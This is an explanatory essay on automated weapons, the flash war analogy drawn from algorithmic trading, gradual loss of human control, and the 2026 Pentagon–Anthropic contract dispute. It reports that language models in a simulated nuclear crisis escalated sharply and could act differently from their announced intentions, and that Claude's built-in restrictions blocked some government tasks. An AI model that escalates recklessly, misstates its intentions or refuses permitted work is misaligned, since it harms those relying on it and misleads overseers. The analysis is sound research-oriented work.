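# Speed pressure in automated defense and the idea of a flash war

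## Why missile defenses were allowed to fire on their own

Many warships and military bases have weapons that can shoot down an incoming missile without a person approving the shot. Armed forces accepted these weapons because a fast, low-flying missile leaves its target a minute or two to respond, and sometimes much less. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, and other writers on military technology have argued that the same shortage of time could remove people from further decisions in war. Automated forces reacting to each other could then, they argue, escalate a clash before anyone stepped in. Such an escalation is called a flash war, after the flash crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices that automated trading drove or at least worsened. Writers on AI safety cite the case as an example of how competition can shift control from people to machines.

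The flash war argument makes claims about reaction time, feedback between machines, rivalry, and whether anyone could call a halt. Missile defense is the evidence for the claim about reaction time, and it has a long record of use in war. The other claims mostly lack wartime evidence.

### Who decides to fire

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Scharre sorts automated systems by how much control a person has while the system runs. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person can supervise or stop it in time.

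The term "autonomous weapon" is used inconsistently, which can mislead. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", but the same report counted some thirty countries with defenses that can fire while humans only supervise. Taken literally, the definition covers those defenses. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what the term means.

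American systems show how the categories work in practice. Aegis, which links a warship's radars to its missiles, lets the crew either approve each engagement or set criteria in advance and have the system fire on whatever meets them while an officer watches. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defense, finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. The Army's Patriot, which defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). So "in the loop" and "on the loop" often describe settings that a crew can switch between on the same launcher.

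C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) protects bases on land with a gun derived from Phalanx, and it keeps a human in the loop. None of the four systems normally runs with a human out of the loop. Scharre's example of a weapon that does is the Harpy, a munition that can circle for more than two and a half hours searching for enemy radars. It dives into the one it finds, and its operators may have no way to call it back.

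### The time limit

The case for letting a machine fire starts with the curve of the Earth. A ship's radar cannot see a missile below the horizon, and attackers fly their missiles low for exactly this reason. A standard approximation, which allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, gives the distance in kilometers at which a radar first sees a target, with both heights in meters:

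distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 m above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 m from at most about 28 km away. If, for illustration, tracking the missile and flying an interceptor out to meet it take 25 seconds together, a person has the rest of the time before the missile arrives to decide whether to fire.

| Missile speed | From first sight to impact | Left for a decision | Per missile, if four arrive together |
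|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (just under the speed of sound) | about 92 s | about 67 s | about 17 s |
| 900 m/s | about 31 s | about 6 s | under 2 s |

In sixty-seven seconds, a trained officer can look at a track, ask a question and give an order, but six seconds leaves time only to press a button. In the last column, where one person deals with the missiles in turn, approving each shot is no longer practical. In what analysts call a saturation attack, so many missiles or rockets arrive at once that human operators cannot deal with each one. Hawley thinks the Army badly misused automation in Patriot, but accepts that a defense against large numbers of ballistic missiles needs it.

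These figures depend on the radar's height. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m, the same formula gives about 235 km, or more than four minutes of warning even against the faster missile. A navy can therefore gain time with better sensors as well as with automation, though the extra warning lasts only until the aircraft has to land or the enemy shoots it down. Even with a six-second window, a person still decides to switch on the automatic mode, usually hours earlier and with much less knowledge of what will come over the horizon.

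Speed alone does not determine whether a defense fires on its own. A mortar shell typically spends less than a minute in the air, yet C-RAM's designers kept an operator, who confirms that each target really is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button. The operator has time to do this because the machine does everything else. Its radars detect and track the incoming round, and its software keeps the gun from firing into a sector around each friendly aircraft. Scharre thinks the system could in theory complete its engagements safely without the operator, but he finds the extra check understandable because the Army designed C-RAM after Patriot batteries had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

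How much delay a defender tolerates depends on the speed of the threat, and probably also on how much harm a late or mistaken shot would do. A mortar shell that gets through may do limited damage to a large base, whereas a single anti-ship missile can cripple a ship along with its defenses.

### What made the delegation acceptable

Scharre counted at least 30 countries with air, rocket or missile defenses that have a human-on-the-loop mode, in which the system can fire on its own while a person supervises and can stop it. The count is a decade old and there seems to be no comparable newer one, so it is best treated as a minimum.

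These weapons drew little objection for most of their history, in good part because of how armed forces used them. They target objects such as missiles and rockets, not people. Few harmless things look like a missile diving at a ship, so targets are easier to recognize than they would be in a street. The weapons defend places with people in them, so the crew can watch them work and will suffer if they work badly. The crew controls each weapon through a cable, which nobody can jam from a distance, and can disable it by hand if the software stops responding to commands.

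US policy includes most of these conditions. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires an extra review of many of them by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons that work under an operator's supervision and defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets. The 2023 edition added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These weapons do not have to protect people who are present, so there is much less assurance that someone is close enough to shut them off.

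The exemption may have changed again. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Also in June, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to warn that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied troops. Gallego credited the 2023 rules with keeping weapons within set areas and ensuring that operators could shut them off.

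### How much harm a failure can do

Scharre's name for the quantity that these conditions hold down is damage potential: the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. Scharre lists what it depends on, including the destructive power of each shot, the speed of engagements, the delay before correction, the amount of ammunition and the weapon's reach, but gives no formula. For a weapon firing at a steady rate, a rough one is easy to write:

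damage potential ≈ hazard per shot × rate of fire × delay before correction

A hypothetical launcher begins misidentifying friendly two-seat aircraft as missiles. It fires once every ten seconds and hits every time, and its supervisor needs 40 seconds to notice and stop it. The error would kill 8 people (2 lives per shot × 0.1 shots per second × 40 seconds). If the launcher needed approval before each shot and its operator recognized the mistake after the first, 2 people would die. If nobody could intervene, it would keep firing until it ran out of aircraft or ammunition, and with a magazine of 16 missiles it could kill up to 32 people.

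Ten launchers running the same program have the same fault, so if all ten meet the same conditions, the 8 becomes 80. People make mistakes too, but Scharre argues that thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment.

The example flatters the human in the loop in one respect. It assumes an operator who notices.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years, learned this from a contractor's engineer. Patriot covers lower and far more crowded airspace, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles moved too fast for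 humans to control each step directly, so crews switched to automatic. The Army judged the results a triumph, and caution about the mode faded. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about reliance on it, but by his own account the warning had no effect.

The first shootdown came early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot battery misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radars, so the battery itself appeared to be under threat. An electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft should have exposed the mistake, but it failed, as it had in many training exercises. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and could not fire without the operator's approval. The operator accepted the classification and approved the shot, which killed both of the Tornado's crew.

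Commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before any further launch. This precaution contributed to the next accident, on April 2, when electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director, the officer running the engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, in which a ready launcher fires when a target is on the screen. The first available launcher fired a missile, which flew to where the target should have been, turned on its own seeker, and most likely locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot was the third airman killed by Patriot in the campaign.

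Scharre writes elsewhere in the same report that humans were in the loop for both engagements. That seems too generous for the second, because the tactical director gave an order without knowing it would cause a launch, which is hardly approval. Directive 3000.09, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), now requires controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators", and the tactical director's order clearly illustrates the need for them.

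Patriot's record of hitting friendly aircraft during the invasion looks much worse per engagement than per sortie. It fired in 11 engagements and hit friendly aircraft in 2 of them, or 18 percent. (Hawley calls all 11 ballistic missile engagements, which does not fit the Tornado; Scharre counts them simply as engagements.) Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot hit about one in 20,000. The coalition deployed 60 batteries, and a Defense Science Board task force estimated the possible encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft in the millions. The low rate per sortie explains how crews could come to trust the system, but the rate per engagement is the better measure of human control because it covers the occasions when someone was supposed to exercise judgment.

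Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's judgment without checking it automation bias. Army investigators found that this tendency was part of the culture around Patriot, and that training rewarded drills over thinking. The Army general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that any crew can stay alert under those conditions. An operator who sees only the machine's own label for a target also has nothing to check it against, so requiring the operator's approval delays firing without adding much protection. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

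Scharre argues that crews and commanders limited the damage by stopping the system after each accident, and that a Patriot nobody could stop might have killed many more people. This counterfactual is plausible because the conditions for another mistake recurred. A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade batteries to launch without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. This protected friendly pilots, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery could get authorization through the chain of command. Patriot did not fire again in the campaign. Hawley attributes the absence of further harm to luck, since Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

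## From the 2010 flash crash to the idea of a flash war

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved one automated system and its crew, whereas a flash war would involve at least two systems on opposing sides, each reacting to the other. The best-documented examples of this kind of interaction come from commerce, and the simplest is the automated pricing of a book about flies.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

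In the spring of 2011, a biologist looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on how flies develop. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

Two sellers' pricing programs had produced that figure. One seller, profnath, always charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, which made its copy the cheapest by a sliver. The other, bordeebook, charged 1.27059 times profnath's price. Michael Eisen, whose lab wanted the book, guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere to fill an order. Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price in every round of repricing:

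0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate a price grows tenfold in about ten rounds. The price reached $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) recounts that profnath noticed and stepped in that day.

The same arithmetic applies to any two parties that respond to each other in proportion. If side A responds to B's actions with *a* times as much force, and B responds to A's with *b* times as much, then after *n* rounds the exchange is (*a* × *b*)ⁿ times its original size. It grows if the product exceeds 1 and dies out if the product is below 1. If *a* is 1.5, for example, the exchange fades when *b* is 0.6, because the product is 0.9, but grows when *b* is 0.8, because the product is 1.2, even though B still responds less strongly than A. Neither side can tell from its own program alone whether the exchange will grow or fade.

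Faster programs would have shortened each round, but the price would still have grown by a factor of 1.268 per round. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, several hours passed between one seller's change and the other's, and the pattern continued for a week. Either seller could have stopped it at any point by looking at the listing. The case is good evidence that two sensible rules can combine to push a price out of control, but the price rose so far because the sellers neglected it.

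### The crash of May 6, 2010

The 2010 flash crash took minutes, but how it happened is less clear. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length.

At 2:32 p.m., with prices already volatile and buyers growing scarce, a mutual fund company began selling about $4.1 billion worth of E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. It used a program to sell the 75,000 contracts at a target rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, as did slower investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs sold the matching shares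 as they bought E-minis, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

The clearest feedback loop in the official account involved high-frequency traders and the fund's program. The traders keep only small holdings, so they soon sold what they had bought, often to one another. Those sales added to the trading volume, and the program's quota was tied to volume. If trading rises from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, a 9 percent quota rises from 9,000 to 18,000, even if the extra trades are the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

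By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Seconds later, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. E-mini trading then halted automatically for five seconds, and prices steadied. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because customers had left standing instructions to sell if the price dropped below a set level. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly regained its earlier price.

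The regulators' account did not settle what caused the crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the account that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to worrying economic news from Europe that had unsettled markets all day. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders designed to execute immediately, which would make it an unlikely cause of the plunge. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen then examined the program's trades and found that half its orders were designed to execute immediately.

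In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, mainly by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others react to false supply or demand. The CFTC's head of enforcement said that this conduct had contributed to an order imbalance that was "one of the conditions that led to the flash crash". The trader pleaded guilty the following year, which established that the spoofing took place, but how much of the fall it explains is still unresolved.

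Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether fast traders caused the crash, using records of every account that traded the E-mini that day and on the three days before. They compared second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in price. For high-frequency traders, the relationship was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, while for slower market makers it changed. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund was trying to sell. The fast traders therefore probably did not start the fall and could not have absorbed the fund's selling, although they seem to have made the fall steeper by competing with the fund for the remaining buyers.

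The fast trading programs did nothing out of the ordinary, so a test on a calm day would have found no fault in them. A weapon could likewise pass its trials and still contribute to a disaster. But the crash is a less clear example of runaway feedback than the bookseller case, because a very large sale in a market short of buyers can cause a steep fall without a feedback loop. Economists had models of such crashes before 2010.

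### From trading programs to weapons

Alexander Velez-Green (2015) used the phrase "flash war" in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, published in Defense One in April 2015 as governments met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The phrase may be older, but this is an early use that spells out the analogy. Velez-Green was then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in the program that Scharre directed, so the two writers' versions of the argument are not independent.

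Velez-Green built the case on the booksellers, the flash crash and a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be larger and did not report the alert as genuine. No second machine was involved, so the incident mainly shows the value of a skeptical person. Velez-Green also writes that the fund's program sold as fast as possible in the flash crash, omitting the most relevant detail, that the program's pace depended on everyone else's trading.

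The essay's main example of a flash war takes place in computer networks. Country A breaks into Country B's systems to steal information. B's defenses automatically trace the intrusion and attack the computers it came from, and A's defenses counterattack. As the attacks mount, they cross preset thresholds that extend the retaliation to new networks. An official who noticed in time could order B's defenses to stop, but that would leave B exposed to A's continuing attacks. Velez-Green noted that striking back in this way was neither current nor planned US policy, and that doing so was feasible but extremely difficult.

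The outcome depends heavily on the thresholds. If a defense only disabled the attacking computers, A would have less to attack with, and the exchange might well shrink. The product of the two responses rises above 1 because of the preset widening, which a person has to write into the software.

Scharre's 2016 report added that trading firms hide their algorithms from competitors, so nobody can work out in advance how two algorithms will interact. If a firm's program were predictable, others could exploit it, as spoofers do. Armed forces have the same reasons to hide their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when they may fire. Scharre brought the comparison to a wider public in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), warning that a flash war would be "downright disastrous". Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* discusses at length the danger of machines outpacing human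 deliberation.

Altmann and Sauer (2017) give the most concrete military version in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They imagine a political crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software must react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. The software could mistake sunlight glinting off metal for a rocket flame and launch a counterattack. The two sides could never test how their swarms would interact, because neither would share its software with the other. Altmann and Sauer limit the claim to opponents who both have such weapons. They insist that the danger is more than theoretical, but the precedents they cite for runaway interaction are again the booksellers and the flash crash.

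| In the market | In a flash war | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Trading programs | Autonomous weapons, automated cyber defenses | Weapons run out; a program can trade all day |
| Orders to buy and sell | Attacks and counterattacks | Orders arrive almost instantly; many weapons do not |
| Hidden algorithms | Secret rules of engagement | Commanders can change the rules as a crisis develops |
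| Spoofed orders | Decoys and feints | An enemy may want the escalation itself |
| Falling prices | Rising violence | Prices recover; the dead do not |

Withdrawal is usually less dangerous with automated weapons than with trading programs. When trading programs and market makers withdrew in 2010, the price fell faster because the market depended on their staying. Weapons that stop firing when conditions look strange would usually calm a clash, provided the other side did not take advantage of the pause. But the exchanges could cancel many of the worst trades afterward, while the sinking of a ship cannot be undone, and war has no neutral authority that can halt the fighting.

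### Decisions and weapons move at different speeds

Philanthropists who fund work on AI risk met the argument in Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, which the author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. One reader there raised what is probably the best objection to it. A flash war can happen only where the pace of escalation depends on how fast each side decides. If it depends on how fast the weapons travel, then quicker decisions gain little. The time for one side to decide and for its attack to arrive is roughly:

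time per round ≈ time to decide + time for the attack to arrive

The effect of automation then varies greatly with the setting. The figures below are illustrative and assume that a human decision takes five minutes and an automated one takes one second.

| Setting | Attack arrives in | Round with a human decision | Round with an automated decision | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles over 500 km at 900 m/s | about 9 min | about 14 min | about 9 min | 1.5 times |
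| Drones over 1 km at 50 m/s | 20 s | about 5 min | 21 s | 15 times |
| Prepared network attack | 1 s | about 5 min | 2 s | 150 times |

Ten rounds between the missile forces would take an hour and a half even with full automation. That leaves little time for diplomacy, but enough for a head of government to learn what is happening. Ten rounds between the cyber defenses would take 20 seconds. The assumptions in the last row favor the flash war argument, because both sides are assumed to already have access to the other's networks and to be able to tell at once who attacked them.

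The reader applied this argument to nuclear weapons. A country that sees missiles coming has until they land to respond. Responding sooner rarely helps, whereas responding to a false alarm would be a catastrophe. Judging by past near misses, it is better to wait for more sensors to report. On this view, some automation would make war less likely. If the Soviet Union had used a wider range of sensors in 1983, the false alarm might never have reached Petrov.

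Ruhl accepted that weapons impose physical limits on the pace of war, but replied that a fast exchange could start a slower one. An automated cyber clash might spread to a country's nuclear command computers, and its leaders might mistake the intrusion for preparations for a first strike. This is plausible, but it differs from the original claim because people with minutes or hours to think would make the decision to escalate.

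Missile defense is also unlikely to start a loop, because shooting down an incoming missile gives the attacker nothing new to retaliate against. That changes if a system fires back at the launcher. Altmann and Sauer observe that some defenses can already target the source of incoming fire automatically, and those deserve closer attention than the Phalanx guns.

Machine speed could also cause escalation through human fear. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, a defense researcher, argues that a government facing weapons that act at machine speed may strike first because it expects to lose quickly if it waits. Fighting at that speed could also leave governments too little time to signal each other, and software built to exploit every opening might treat an enemy's deliberate restraint as a chance to attack. The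 first danger requires no interaction between machines and would exist even if the feared weapons never fired.

### What the experiments tested

Laird also contributed to *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report that drew on a war game in which human players commanded forces equipped with autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, as the flash war argument predicts. Because people decide how the machines behave in such a game, the result is evidence that informed people find the mechanism believable, but it cannot show how real control software would interact.

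In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) removed the human players. Three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

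GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 in open-ended games, a level of nuclear posturing, to 900, past the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. It won none of its open-ended games against the other models but three quarters of those with a deadline. Claude's median was about 850 in both kinds of game. GPT-5.2 twice reached full nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a lesser action (scored at 950 and 725), which a random "accident" built into the simulation raised to the maximum. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

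The jump from 175 to 900 is striking, but GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games against the other models and eight with a deadline. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadline and scenario, but he credits the deadline because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

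The deadline was a turn after which the game would end, not a limit on thinking time, and the two models together wrote roughly 2,400 words of reasoning per turn. They also moved simultaneously, so neither could react to the other's current move. Payne tested the pressure to gamble before a defeat becomes final, which human leaders know well. A test of the flash war argument would keep the scenario and both sides' rules fixed and vary only the delay before each reply, with a person able to intervene, and neither experiment did this.

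## How competition could take decisions away from people

A flash war could start only if governments on both sides had already let machines decide when to shoot back. The record of missile defense does not show that they would. A ship's crew accepts automatic fire because a missile is approaching and radar detected it late, but nothing physical stops a general from taking an hour to choose which bridge to bomb. The argument that delegation will spread beyond defense is based on rivalry, since an enemy who needs only a minute to choose may bomb several bridges in that hour.

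### From a fixed deadline to a race

Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy in 2018 that armed forces were racing to build more autonomous drones, missiles and cyberweapons because fast reactions are as great an advantage in battle as they ever were. On this view, the pressure that produced Aegis could spread to much of the rest of warfare. Scharre pointed to Chinese military academics who had speculated about a "battlefield singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Robert Work, US deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, raised a similar worry when he asked how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster than American forces did, even if those decisions were worse.

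Missile defenses face a different pressure from the one Work had in mind. An incoming missile sets a deadline, and a ship that can already meet it with ten seconds to spare gains little from reacting faster. In an arms race in speed, rivals automate more decisions because each fears being slower than the other, so there is no speed at which either can stop. A headquarters that can plan a strike in an hour has an advantage over an enemy that needs two hours, but loses it if the enemy cuts its time to ten minutes. Aegis and Phalanx are therefore good evidence that armed forces will delegate decisions to machines when people can't react in time, but much weaker evidence that they will do so to outpace each other.

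### A game of delegation

A small game, with numbers invented for illustration, shows the conditions the argument depends on. Two countries each choose between keeping human approval for attacks and automating them. A country that automates also loses *c* from its result, to account for the friendly fire and unintended escalation it expects from its own machines. In each cell, the first number is country A's result and the second is B's.

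| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | −2, 4 − *c* |
| A automates | 4 − *c*, −2 | 1 − *c*, 1 − *c* |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 − *c* by automating, so A automates only if *c* is below 1. If B automates, A gets −2 by keeping human approval and 1 − *c* by automating, so A automates if *c* is below 3.

When *c* is below 1, then, both countries automate whatever they expect of each other. With *c* at 0.5, each ends up with 0.5, although each could have had 3 if both had held back. When *c* is above 3, neither automates. Between 1 and 3, each does what it expects the other to do. If A puts the probability that B will automate at *p*, automating is the better choice for A when

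*p* > (*c* − 1) / 2

When *c* is 2, A automates if it thinks B is more likely than not to automate, but when *c* is 1.2, any chance above 10 percent is enough. In this range, two governments that would both prefer to keep human approval can still abandon it for fear that the other will. The talk of a battlefield singularity therefore has some importance even if it never becomes Chinese policy, because an American official who takes it for a plan will raise the estimate of *p*. Outsiders would also find it hard to correct that estimate by inspecting the weapons, since the same Patriot launcher can wait for approval or fire without it.

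Each government chooses based on its estimate of *c*, which may be wrong. If both believe it is 0.5 when it is really 2, both automate and each ends up with −1. The US Army made this kind of error when it came to trust Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War.

Work's question is about the −2, the loss to a country that keeps human approval while its rival automates. If the rival's machines are fast but bad, that loss may be small. If it were 0, Country A would follow B only if *c* were below 1, and there would be no range in which fear alone could drive automation. The argument for an arms race in speed therefore holds only if the slower country suffers a very large loss, which a rival's fast machines don't guarantee.

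### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Writers on AI safety treat the military case as an example of a more general pattern. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue that AI speeds up war, which makes AI more necessary for fighting it, and that automated retaliation could turn an accident into a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how institutions hand decisions to AI, become unable to manage without it, and then hand over more. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) extends the reasoning to AI in general, because waiting for a person takes time and competition rewards those who stop doing it.

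Speed pressure carries two different dangers. A flash war would be over in minutes or hours, while a gradual loss of human authority can happen without a crash or an exchange of fire. Suppose an officer reviews proposed targets for eight hours a day. At 40 targets a day, the officer has 12 minutes for each. If software begins to propose 480 a day, the officer has one minute for each and, because of automation bias, tends to accept what the software proposes. A human is still formally in the loop, since the officer approves every strike, but the software in practice makes most of the choices.

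Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, list escalation and gradual disempowerment as separate risks. They also describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an American program meant to connect sensors and forces across the military services. It uses AI mainly to sort and analyze incoming information, with increasing speed and autonomy, so that commanders can decide faster. Although this kind of software doesn't fire weapons, it affects what commanders know when they give the order to fire.

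Handing over a decision does not always mean losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can have control at one level and lose it at another, and they can lose it without any machine gaining it. By this definition, an Aegis crew that switches to automatic gives up control over individual shots but gains control over whether the ship survives, which it cares about most. A crew that insisted on approving each shot against a saturation attack would probably lose both. To judge how much control people have lost, it is therefore better to ask whether they can still change the goal and whether they learn of mistakes soon enough to act on them than to count the decisions machines make.

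A gradual loss of human decision-making seems more likely than a flash war, because it doesn't require opposing machines that amplify each other's responses or weapons that arrive within seconds. It is also harder to test for, since there may be no single day when anyone could say it had happened.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought publicly for much of 2026 over delegation to AI. US defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's language model, Claude, since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for military users barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*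 (2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the demand on a podcast in March 2026 by describing a hypothetical missile attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In his scenario, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell what to shoot at. Michael considered an automated response low-risk because it would take place in space, against "something that's trying to get you". He said Anthropic offered exceptions for this case and for a drone swarm, but he concluded that "exceptions doesn't work" because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

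Anthropic replied that today's leading AI systems are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that an error by Claude could contribute to the deaths of American service members or civilians. The two sides were partly talking about different periods. Michael wanted a partner for weapons that would "someday" be real, while Anthropic was describing its current models. In the terms of the game, Anthropic thought *c* was high, and Michael did not want a contract that would still assume a high *c* after it had fallen. His concern supports revising the limits as models improve more strongly than it supports having no limits.

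Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also discussed the missile scenario in early December 2025, and the two sides give different accounts of the exchange. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract language allowed missile defense. Michael later said in a court declaration that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic "in real time" for an exception. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

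Michael's remark on the podcast that Anthropic offered an exception is compatible with both accounts. The accounts disagree about whether permission would have been written into the contract or requested by phone. With 90 seconds to respond, only permission in the contract would have been useful.

Even if Michael is right about the threat, the missile example supports a much narrower demand than "all lawful uses." Defending against a missile has most of the features that made letting ships' weapons fire automatically acceptable, such as a target that few harmless things resemble. "All lawful uses" could also cover a weapon that spends hours searching for people, which has none of those features. The 90 seconds also don't explain why the Pentagon needs a language model, since Aegis and Phalanx could fire automatically long before language models existed.

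Michael's point about contracts is stronger, because nobody can list two decades of exceptions in advance. But a contract can exempt a category, as the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 does for certain supervised defenses. That category seems to cover another of Michael's examples, a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones. It might need to be broader to cover interceptors in space, which have no crew beside them.

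The Pentagon also worried about depending on Anthropic, even where reaction time was not at issue. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the operation had used Claude, a question Anthropic has described as routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael, who was alarmed that a guardrail or refusal might leave troops at risk in "the next fight" and that the Pentagon had no alternative supplier. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, complains more generally that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

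According to the evidence before the district court, Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, so the company could not switch one off during a battle. A model can still refuse a request on its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that a federal appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks requested by government users.

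Michael's remedy was to bring in more AI companies, which makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them but does not reduce its dependence on AI. This is close to what *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to SecurityWeek, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Competition among American suppliers weakened the limits most visibly, although Michael also cited competition with China. A company that insists on a restriction can lose the work to one that does not, even if the first company is right about the risk. However, the Pentagon's terms would permit delegating decisions to AI without requiring it, so the military could keep its own rule requiring human approval even where no contract demands it.

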